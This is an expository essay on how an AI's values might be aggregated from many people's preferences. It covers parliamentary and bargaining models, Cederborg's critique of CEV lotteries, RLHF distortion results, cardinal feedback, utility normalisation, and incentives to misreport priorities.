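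Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss another fallback, in which every theory gets the worst available outcome by its own standards. The deal can then depend on options that nobody wants. They describe a grant-maker with three serious applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. No one would fund the fourth, but its presence could lower the fallback and so change the choice among the other three. To avoid this, they suggest counting only options on the frontier when setting the fallback. This precaution would matter a great deal for a powerful AI, which could bring about outcomes much worse than anyone has yet imagined.

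### The parliamentary model

The lottery entered the debate about AI through a proposal for handling moral doubt. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is correct could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who assigns 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to get this.

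With ordinary voting, the egoists' delegates could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if chance settled the vote, so that an option with 10 percent of the votes would have a 10 percent chance of winning. This makes them bargain as though any minority might get its way. The option with the most votes actually always wins, which the delegates don't know, so the person never has to act on a less popular option that won by chance.

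Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and slightly prefer the pie. Another 30 object to harming pigs but not clams, 10 object to harming either, and 20 think that eating pork is always wrong. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord think it would probably win, because the delegates who object to the other dishes have good reason to bargain with others not to vote for those dishes.

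The result can depend on how many decisions the parliament takes at once. If A and B sent delegates to a separate parliament for each of their four questions, neither could offer a concession on growth in return for one on animals. Combining every question into one vote allows every trade, but Newberry and Ord warn that the decision may become too complex to give practical guidance. When three equal blocs rank three options in different orders, separate votes can also produce a cycle in which a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

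Arbital's parliamentary version of CEV replaces the moral theories with people, so that delegates for billions of extrapolated humans decide what the AI will do. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, thinks this change undermines the model. It would be strange for someone to believe in two moral theories, one of which demanded that the other suffer, but among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer.

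### How a lottery rewards hostile preferences

A hostile preference is a sincere wish for others to fare badly, rather than a bargaining tactic. In an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg argues that the parliamentary version would give people with such wishes enormous power, even if the AI understood everyone perfectly and each delegate represented its person faithfully.

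Suppose a small group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates can vote for this maximum punishment. All the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so the heretics' delegates have to treat even a few such votes as a real danger. The fanatics would give up their small chance of the maximum punishment for a near-certainty of a lesser one. If the heretics would also rather have the lesser punishment than risk the maximum, their delegates agree to vote for it. The AI then carries out the option with the most votes instead of holding a lottery, so nearly everyone receives the lesser punishment.

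The lesser punishment could still be horrific. Cederborg argues that its only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse, which a very capable AI could surely do. People with hostile wishes might also accept other concessions. In the 2025 post, a man called Bill thinks everyone else deserves to suffer, and the others have to give him something to stop him voting for it. The worse the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for.

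In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, then for the other 99 percent, a 99 percent chance of heaven adds 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of hell subtracts 1.00, so the lottery is worth −0.01. They would do better to give all resources to the 1 percent in exchange for a promise not to create hell, since that would be worth 0.

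These figures show the most that the 99 percent would give up. The 1 percent might accept less, though the people most committed to harming others would require the most resources. Suppose the 1 percent gain nothing from other people's heaven. If they value hell no more than having all the resources for their other purposes, then 1 percent of the resources is worth at least as much to them as their 1 percent chance of creating hell. If they value hell 100 times as much, they will accept nothing less than all the resources.

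Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that something similar can happen between moral theories. Under the bargaining rule they study, a theory with only 1 percent probability can win outright if the fallback, which applies when the theories fail to agree, is disastrous by its rival's standards but not by its own. For example, suppose the unlikely theory favors option A, its rival favors option B, and the fallback is no worse than B by the unlikely theory's standards. By their formula, A is chosen if, by the rival's standards, the loss in going from A to the fallback is more than 99 times the loss in going from B to A.

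Yudkowsky's example does not depend on chance. Suppose 1 percent of people own 1 percent of all resources and may use them to make others suffer. If each unit spent on suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, the total is again −0.01. Equal shares are safer than a lottery only if the rules of ownership forbid such uses. The status quo offers some protection because hostile people today don't have the means to create a hell.

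### Attempts at repair

One proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. Delegates for the fanatics could no longer vote to punish everyone, since punishment makes its victims worse off. Cederborg objects that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off, so the delegates would have no permitted options.

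Two determined people are enough to cause this. Suppose Bob believes that any powerful AI has a duty to punish Dave for heresy. Bob would rather have no AI at all than one that neglects this duty, however rich it makes him. Dave objects to being punished. If the fallback is a world without the AI, Dave is worse off than in the fallback if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off by his own values if it doesn't. No action satisfies both of them, so even a cleverer AI couldn't find one.

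Most hostile people would probably accept some offer. Suppose an AI can produce 12 units, and a fanatic counts every unit that goes to five heretics as a unit lost to himself. If he gets seven and each heretic gets one, he gains two units overall and the heretics gain too. Fanatics and heretics trade in ordinary markets today, which suggests that few people are as uncompromising as Bob. But in a population of billions, one such person may be enough to prevent agreement. If the designers leave out the people whom no offer would satisfy, the best terms go to those who are only just willing to accept an offer.

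The designers therefore can't require a package for an AI's values to leave every person at least as well off, judged by all of that person's values. They would have to bargain with groups instead of individuals, or decide that some losses don't count. For instance, they might count effects on Bob's own life but not his distress that Dave goes unpunished.

Another fix is to drop the lottery and let the largest bloc win. This stops a tiny group from dominating everyone, but it lets a majority harm a minority. Cederborg imagines a 51 percent majority that agrees about everything and mildly wants to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Under any voting rule that always picks an option able to beat each of the others head to head, the AI would hurt the minority, no matter how desperately they opposed it. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would give up the idea, because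 persecution can lead to civil war. A majority backed by a powerful AI might face no such risk.

The designers could also exclude hostile preferences altogether. Few people would defend a wish for eternal torture, so the project might not lose much support. But the designers would have to decide which preferences are hostile before the parties had agreed on anything. For example, some members of A may want people who mistreat animals to suffer for it, and designers could disagree about whether that is a demand for justice or a wish to hurt.

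Arbital proposes a filter of this kind for its case of the 90 percent who want to hurt artificial people. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead to. It then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to get a yes or no vote on the result. If the answer is no, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. It then repeats the vote and shuts down if the answer is still no. Arbital reasons that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can't complain if the designers unilaterally exclude them. But the process gives only the contributors a veto, and it depends on their moral judgement being better than the majority's.

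### A say in what the AI wants for each person

Cederborg believes the problem has a more basic cause than the lottery. An AI that takes its goals from billions of people will adopt preferences about each of them, and an ordinary person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, has almost no say in what the AI comes to want for him. The 2023 post suggests that the AI should ignore any preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for his wellbeing or Steve approves of the AI's taking it into account. Everyone else would have the same protection. The fanatics could then no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics would not need to make concessions to avoid it.

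The 2025 post argues that no AI can both give people this influence and do whatever the group wants. In Cederborg's example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him and feels just as strongly as he does, and nobody disagrees about anything else. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, but one that gives him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that ordinary people should oppose every AI that simply does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. Something good for a group may be bad for its members, just as a person who wants to upload their mind to a computer and leave their body behind wants something bad for their cells.

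Cederborg considers this influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design provides it. The answer depends partly on what makes a preference "about" someone. A wish that the police stop Steve from killing his neighbour is about Steve, and he may not approve of it, but few people would want the AI to ignore it. The wish is also about the neighbour's safety, so the AI would need a way to decide between the two descriptions. The exception for concern about wellbeing is also disputable, since a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul.

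The rule could determine which questions A and B are allowed to trade. Suppose B wants the AI to read everyone's messages in order to catch criminals. If this counts as a preference about each person whose messages are read, any member of A can refuse, and B can't obtain that member's consent by making a concession to A on animals. If it counts as a preference about public safety, A and B can still trade over privacy. The rule also protects only the people whose preferences the AI consults. Animals and any minds created later would need some other protection.

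### How much a few hostile people could demand

Critics of Cederborg's argument reply that true fanatics are rare, so their chance of winning a lottery would be tiny. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much harm the fanatics would do if they won. The table uses Yudkowsky's scale to show the largest share of all resources that everyone else would give up to avoid the lottery, assuming everyone else has linear values.

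| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | 1 percent are hostile | 0.1 percent are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 10 times as bad | 11 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 100 times as bad | everything | 10 percent |
| 1,000 times as bad | everything | everything |

If hostile people are ten times rarer, they can demand as much only if hell is about ten times worse. The same advantage can arise in a small group. A reader of the 2023 post suggests that five people sharing out cake and spankings could reach a bad bargain if one of them were a sadist.

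Some critics also doubt that hell would be so much worse than heaven is good. Evolved creatures may be able to suffer much more intensely than they can feel pleasure, but future minds designed for happiness might not have this imbalance. If technology can produce great happiness with no more resources than great suffering, the first row of the table applies, and a hostile 1 percent could get at most 2 percent of the resources. This is a guess about minds that don't yet exist, and people might still care more about preventing the worst outcome than about achieving the best.

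Reflection may remove hostile wishes before any bargaining begins, possibly for everyone. People who call for eternal torture may be confused about the facts or about what they are asking for, and an extrapolated version of them might be horrified. But some people hold as a basic moral conviction that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and learning more facts need not change that. An extrapolation that always removed such convictions would have a moral judgement built into it, much as a filter would.

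A commenter on the 2025 post makes the more practical objection that developers are more likely to build an AI that follows instructions than one that takes its goals from all of humanity, partly because they would prefer an AI that serves their own goals. Cederborg replies that the first kind of AI could lead to the second. Arbital itself presents CEV as coming only after a more limited AI has dealt with the most urgent dangers, and a coalition of governments that controlled such an AI might then choose a design that answers to everyone. The coalition might not have long to examine that choice. By Cederborg's account, seven years passed between Arbital's 2016 description of the parliamentary version and the note in which Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem with its fallback.

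## Measuring how strongly people care

The trade between groups A and B depends on knowing how each group divides its points, not just which side it takes on each question. A and B could take the same sides but have reversed priorities, with A putting 5 points on animals and 60 on growth, and B putting 40 on animals and 10 on growth. If A then decided on animals and B on growth, with the other questions split evenly, A would score 22.5 and B 35, both less than the 50 they would each get from splitting every question evenly.

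A trade requires cardinal feedback, which measures how much someone prefers one option to another. Most of the data that developers use to train language models on human preferences is ordinal feedback, which records only which option someone prefers.

### What a count of preferences leaves out

RLHF trains a language model to score highly on a reward model but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, without letting it drift too far from the original model. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a person chooses answer X over answer Y as

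P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y))))

Here *u* is how much the person values an answer, and β is how reliably their choices follow their values. If the person values both answers equally, they have an even chance of choosing either. As the gap in value grows, the chance that they choose the one they value more approaches 1. Standard RLHF fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, treating them as the slightly inconsistent choices of one person.

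Suppose six users each gain 1 from answer X and nothing from answer Y, while four users each gain 10 from Y and nothing from X. X is worth 6 in total and Y is worth 40. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The reward model scores X higher, and the language model learns to give X.

Mistakes help here because people make more of them when they care less. If β is 1, each of the six chooses X 73 percent of the time, while the four almost always choose Y. X then wins 44 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours Y. If β is 2, the six choose X 88 percent of the time, so X wins 53 percent of the comparisons and the reward model wrongly favours X. Counting wins gives the right answer only if the six choose against their own preference more than one time in six.

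### How much a training method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users to the average utility of the model the method produces. In the example with users who never make mistakes, the ratio is 40 to 6, or about 6.7. They put every user's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, let users differ in any way, and assume that each chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model.

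They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This holds for any number of users. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit exactly. For RLHF, the paper proves only that distortion can't exceed the square of the limit, and that it can reach roughly β when β is large. The table shows the values calculated from the formulas. The RLHF column assumes no limit on how far the model may move from the original.

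| β | How often people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 percent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3 percent | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995 percent | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | almost always | 10 | 100 |

The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes were the only sign of how much they cared.

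Gölz and colleagues prove the limit by constructing a population whose choices hide the best answer. With β at 10, suppose that just under 5 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority practically always chooses the special answer, while the majority barely cares and chooses against it only 52.5 percent of the time. These effects cancel out, so users' choices split evenly between any two answers and the data don't reveal which answer is special. Yet the special answer's average utility is five times that of any other.

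This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the gap in value grows. The minority's gap is 100 times as large as the majority's, but it moves their choices away from an even split by only 20 times as much, a distortion by a factor of five.

RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original model. Suppose nearly everyone loves answer C, gets a little from answer A and gets nothing from answer B, while a tiny minority wants only B. If the data mostly compare A and B with C, A loses almost every time, and B can win slightly more often because of the minority. The reward model then scores B above A. If the original model almost never produces C, training can't raise C's share by much, so it shifts the model towards B. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no upper limit if the data pair answers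 in certain correlated ways.

Nash learning avoids these larger losses by treating training as a voting game. Two players each choose a mix of answers, and each player's payoff is the margin by which users prefer that player's answers to the other's. The method trains the model towards an equilibrium of this game, which is a mix that no other permitted mix would beat on average. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Nash learning is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, which selects a package by how much each party gains over its fallback. The voting game has no fallback or concessions. In the ten-user example, if nobody makes mistakes, Nash learning picks X, just as RLHF does.

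One way to reduce the loss is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal limit to every group in a chosen list at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method suits a chatbot that knows something about its users, but it doesn't help with a question like growth, where everyone must live under the same policy.

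Another way is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1, someone who chooses X over Y 73 times out of 100 values X about 1 unit more than Y. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions it takes to rank options by average utility. With a simple way of averaging the estimates, halving the gap between two options roughly quadruples the number of repetitions needed. With better methods, halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repetitions. Even so, existing data fall short. One dataset they cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

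Asking the same question repeatedly shows how strongly people care only if they answer afresh each time and sometimes change their minds. People may do that when comparing two similar chatbot answers, but they are much less likely to do it on the questions that divide A and B. A member of A who firmly supports A's side on both animals and growth would give the same two answers a hundred times, and nobody could tell which issue was worth 60 points to that person and which was worth 5.

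### Asking people how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask people directly how strong their preferences are. They prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of answers can always select the most preferred model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two people could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different models. Their ordinal data would be identical, so any algorithm would select the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. The reversed priorities of A and B cause the same problem.

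The theorem concerns comparisons of single answers. Comparing whole models, or whole packages of answers, would reveal which differences matter more to a person. If A says it would rather decide on animals than on growth, that ordinal answer is enough to suggest a trade. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide which of two language models they prefer overall, and the number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of questions.

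They also doubt that the Bradley-Terry model can recover how strongly people care from their choices. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

Five labellers judged how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, making more than 25,000 such judgements in total. In one case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was the error message "#NAME?", and the labelled value of the improvement was 6.34. In another, two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family" differed by only 0.13. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 55.92 percent less squared error than a model trained only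 on choices. Training on amounts would be expected to improve predictions of amounts, so this mainly shows that the labels weren't just noise.

Whitfill and Slocum then ran three experiments comparing training on amounts against direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on ordinal choices without a separate reward model.

| Experiment | Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
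|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that differ on three prompts | Selects the model that the labeller prefers overall | 83.3 percent | 90.3 percent |
| Full training on simulated preferences | Average score from the simulated judge | baseline | 50 percent higher |
| Full training on the collected judgements | Gives the preferred answer | 51.1 percent | 51.6 percent |
| Same | Gives the preferred answer, weighted by amount | 52.8 percent | 56.7 percent |
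| Same | Gives the preferred answer where the difference is stylistic | 66.7 percent | 55.6 percent |

Training on amounts hardly changes how often the model gets things right, but it shifts the successes toward cases that people care about and away from style. The largest improvement came in the simulation, where the method received exact intensities that no human could supply. With real labels, the gains were modest. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent.

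The labellers also never paid anything, and people may name different amounts when the money is real. More importantly for trade, Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy a single set of preferences, which they interpret as the developer's. They show that information about intensity helps in making trade-offs between prompts for one party, but they don't study how to settle a conflict between several parties.

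Later work tries to infer intensity without asking for it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses clues such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Because some people read faster than others, the method compares response times only within the same person's answers. It ranks that person's choices from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. In tests with simulated response times, it matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent of the data.

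For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between labellers to infer how strong a preference is. This makes sense when one answer is plainly better. It would fail on a disputed question, because A and B would split evenly over animals no matter how strongly A felt.

### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

Finding a trade that benefits both A and B doesn't require knowing which group cares more overall. Adding scores across people does, so average utility, and therefore distortion, depends on that comparison. Gölz and colleagues put everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 and use the same β for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β is always multiplied by a gap in value, so someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can look exactly like someone who cares a little but chooses carefully. Using one β for everyone therefore treats the careless chooser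 as caring less than they do.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask what would justify comparing how strongly different people care. They quote the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if some change in the world could serve as that common unit, meaning that each added unit of it raises everyone's utility by the same amount, wherever they start. Money would qualify if an extra dollar were always worth the same to everyone.

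The main objection to comparing people by willingness to pay is that a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone. Suppose B's members are richer, so that B would pay $100 for each of its points and A would pay only $10. A would offer $600 for the decision on animals and B would offer $1,000, although animals are A's highest priority and B's lowest. B would outbid A on the other three questions as well. Caradonna and Raines report that the economist Paul Samuelson called adding up such money measures a "perversion". Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labellers care overall.

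Giving everyone the same number of points, as in the example of A and B, has a similar effect. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares this to giving each voter one vote. Without such a rule, a method that adds up scores favours whoever reports the largest numbers, and a method that helps the person with the lowest score favours whoever reports the smallest.

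However, an equal budget makes the result depend on which questions are on the list. Suppose the designers add a question about settling space, on which B puts 50 points and A puts none. B has to halve its points on everything else, leaving 15 for privacy and 10 for religious observance. If each question goes to the group with more points on it, A now wins privacy with 20 points and religious observance with 15, because B put points on a question that A didn't contest.

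Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have compared more general rules. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for the rule that best gives every person or moral theory an "equal say". One obvious candidate, equal range, sets everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. For A and B this matches an equal budget, since each group scores 100 if it wins everything and 0 if it loses everything.

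They reject equal range because it gives too much weight to views that sort outcomes into just two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Under equal range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian view, so she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist view were a millionth of a percent.

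Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer equal variance, which rescales scores so that each person's are equally spread out around that person's average. Someone who gives every option the same score is indifferent and has no influence on the result. If each person's scores are a point in a space with one dimension for each option, the distance from that point to the nearest indifferent point is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Equal variance therefore puts everyone at the same distance from indifference. The method is already common, and *MPO* (2025) lists several projects that rescale rewards this way when training on more than one set of preferences.

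For A and B, the choice between the two rules makes little difference. There are 16 ways to give each of the four questions wholly to one group or the other. If all 16 count equally, the standard deviation is about 33 for A's scores and 27 for B's. A's is larger because A's score depends so heavily on animals. Equalizing the variances therefore makes each of B's points count about 19 percent more than each of A's, which isn't enough to change which group has the stronger claim on any question.

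Caradonna and Raines show that two rules, adding up scores with equal ranges and multiplying people's gains together, both amount to adding up comparable utilities, but with different common units. Deciding which rule is fair therefore takes an economic or ethical judgement about the unit, which calculation can't provide. The parties would have reason to bargain over the unit, since it affects whose claims look strongest.

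### A voter who wants exactly one outcome

Equal variance can fail badly when there are very many options. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines an AI that knows everyone's utility function perfectly, rescales them all to the same variance, and maximises the sum. One person gives the highest possible score to a single outcome and the lowest to everything else, so almost all of that person's scores are identical. Ordinary people consider many outcomes nearly ideal and many nearly the worst, so their scores are already well spread out. To equalise the variances, the AI has to enormously widen the gap between the unusual person's favourite outcome and the rest. That person then outvotes billions of others, even if they all consider the chosen outcome the worst possible.

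With *N* equally weighted options, a single-outcome voter's favourite lies about √*N* standard deviations above everything else. A's best and worst results are only about three standard deviations apart. If eight billion people each stood to lose that much, their combined loss would be 24 billion standard deviations. On this rough calculation, the single-outcome voter would outweigh them once there were about 6 × 10^20 options. Seventy yes-or-no questions have more possible combinations of answers than that, and a full specification for a powerful AI could easily involve more than seventy.

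With the 16 packages of the original example, the single-outcome voter's favourite would be about four standard deviations above the rest, which is hardly more than A's range. The problem therefore depends on treating tiny variations as separate options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their method needs a measure, which gives every option a weight, and suggest using the probability that the decision-maker would have given each option before learning anything. If the voter's favourite had a weight of one in 10,000, it would be about 100 standard deviations above the rest and would outweigh only 33 people. But almost any reasonable measure would give an exactly specified future far less weight than that.

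Equal range is much less sensitive to this. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* notes that adding copies of existing options doesn't change equal range but does change equal variance, unless someone supplies a measure. Under equal range, the single-outcome voter would be one voter among billions. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises a related difficulty for a rule that compares each person's best result with a random one. It is unclear whether "random" means choosing at random among the AI's possible outputs or among the outcomes they lead to.

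Cederborg's case also requires the AI to settle everything in one decision, which for him is the choice of what successor AI to build. If the AI rescaled scores separately for each yes-or-no question, the single-outcome voter would have no more influence than anyone else. But A's 60 points on animals and 5 on growth would both become 1, and the differences that make trade possible would disappear.

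Finally, the case arises only if the AI maximises the sum of people's scores. A rule that let no large group fall below its fallback would block an outcome that billions of people consider the worst possible, however the AI had rescaled their scores. Without such a rule, the designers would have to hope that no one among billions has preferences like these or pretends to. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that every efficient way of putting people's utilities on a common scale can be manipulated by lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

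## Keeping people from exaggerating what they care about

Once people know that an AI will use their stated priorities to choose a package, they have a reason to misstate them. Suppose A and B each score 50 from an even split if they don't agree. Both groups enter their points into software that applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the package with the largest product of the two groups' gains over the fallback. If both are honest, A gets its way on animals and on two-thirds of religious observance, and B gets the rest. A scores 70 and B scores 76.7.

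Now suppose A reports 35 points for animals, 20 for privacy, 40 for religious observance and 5 for growth. The software gives A all of religious observance as well as animals. This outcome is worth 75 points by A's real priorities, and B's total falls to 70.

A risks little by understating how much it cares about animals, because B put only 10 points on them. If A leaves privacy and growth unchanged, it wins both questions as long as it reports at least 12.5 points for animals and at least 25 for religious observance. Any further points on animals gain A nothing and even count against it, because they make A look well satisfied already when the software divides what is left.

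If A knows B's points exactly, it can do even better by reporting nearly the same points. The table lists reports in the order animals, privacy, religious observance, growth, and each group's score is based on its real priorities.

| Reports | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 70 | 76.7 |
| A reports 35, 20, 40, 5 | 75 | 70 |
| A reports 11, 30, 21, 38 | 87.7 | 51 |
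| Each group reports the other's points | 30 | 23.3 |

In the third row, the groups appear to have almost nothing to trade, so the software gives each of them about half of what seems to be at stake. A uses the small differences between its report and B's to choose which half it gets. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, call this the "fixed-pie lie" because it fits many negotiators' existing belief that the other side wants exactly what they want. They compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two negotiators' rankings of five issues, and lying never left the liar worse off. In a separate study, human participants were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one.

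Lying may shift the gains from one side to the other more than it destroys them. In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) studied a points-based method that divorcing couples have used to divide their property. They found a nearly stable outcome in which one side reports its values honestly and the other reports almost the same values, which leaves the honest side with about half of its own points. They also proved that, under a suitable rule for breaking ties, stable outcomes always exist and produce at least three-quarters of the total benefit that honesty would.

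These results assume that the parties know each other's priorities. If both groups copy each other without expecting the other to lie, as in the last row of the table, each wins mainly the questions it cares about least, and both would prefer the fallback. A can also lose by misjudging B. If B's points are really 50, 20, 10 and 20, A's report of 35, 20, 40 and 5 earns it only 38, while an honest report would have earned it 56. Keeping reports secret therefore discourages lying somewhat, but A can learn a good deal about B's priorities from B's past campaigns.

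### What no rule can guarantee

If at least three outcomes can win, people may rank them in any order, and nothing is left to chance, the only voting rule under which nobody can ever gain by lying is to let one fixed person decide. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published a similar result in 1975. Asking for points instead of rankings doesn't help, because the proof also covers systems in which voters give grades, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains.

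A vote between two options is an exception, because nobody gains by backing the option they like less, but it doesn't measure how strongly people care. Using chance allows a few more exceptions. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that a rule nobody can manipulate must be a random mixture of rules in which either only one person can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. The lottery over which group decides everything is such a mixture, so neither A nor B could gain by lying, but each would expect only 50.

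The forum post *Lying in negotiations* makes a similar argument about bargaining. Suppose one party is honest, and the other knows the honest party's values and is willing to lie. The liar can get any outcome that the bargaining rule would choose for some possible partner by claiming to have that partner's values. A rule that allows more gains from trade therefore gives a liar more outcomes to choose from.

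Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply directly when preferences are restricted, as in the example of A and B, where each group's scores on separate questions add up. Even so, Casella and Sanchez (2022) note in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that few rules secure both honesty and efficient decisions without payments.

Payments don't fully solve the problem either. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own valuation, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap. They prove that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can at once make honesty each person's best strategy, leave both willing to take part whatever their valuation, and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

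In one example, a buyer and a seller each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade even though both could gain. A sale happens only if the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. No other voluntary procedure achieves a larger total gain on average, yet only 56 percent of worthwhile sales take place. Because these are the most valuable sales, they still bring 84 percent of the possible gain.

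The theorem concerns one object and money, so it doesn't carry over exactly to an AI's values. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) also shows an exception, in which efficient trade can be possible if the value of money to a person depends on whether they own the object. But A and B have the same motive as the buyer and seller, because each can insist on the fallback and gains by hiding how little it would accept. A specification that protects people's right to refuse more securely may therefore miss more packages that both groups would have welcomed.

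### Linking many decisions

These limits weaken when the same people face many similar decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, imagine two people choosing between two options. Each is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to care weakly (1 point) or strongly (2 points). If they make only one decision, both claim to care strongly.

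Suppose instead that they face 100 such decisions, and each person must report a strong preference for the first option exactly 25 times, a weak one 25 times, and the same for the second option. Anyone who exaggerates a weak preference now has to understate a strong one. Someone who can't predict where the other person will report strong preferences does best to save their own strong reports for the decisions they care about most.

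The quota forces some lies, because a person may care strongly about 30 of the decisions where they favour one option when the quota is 25. But Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the share of such lies shrinks towards zero, and in every equilibrium people's benefits approach what they would get if everyone were honest. The share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions. For bargaining over a sale, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined procedure whose losses shrink exponentially.

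Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later corrected the original paper's claim that people would lie only as often as the quota forces them to. Suppose a person must report A, B and C once each over three decisions, but their true preferences are A, A and B. They could lie once, by reporting A, C and B. But if getting C in the second decision would be terrible, they would rather report A, B and C, which takes two lies. The share of lies still falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows, so the main result still holds.

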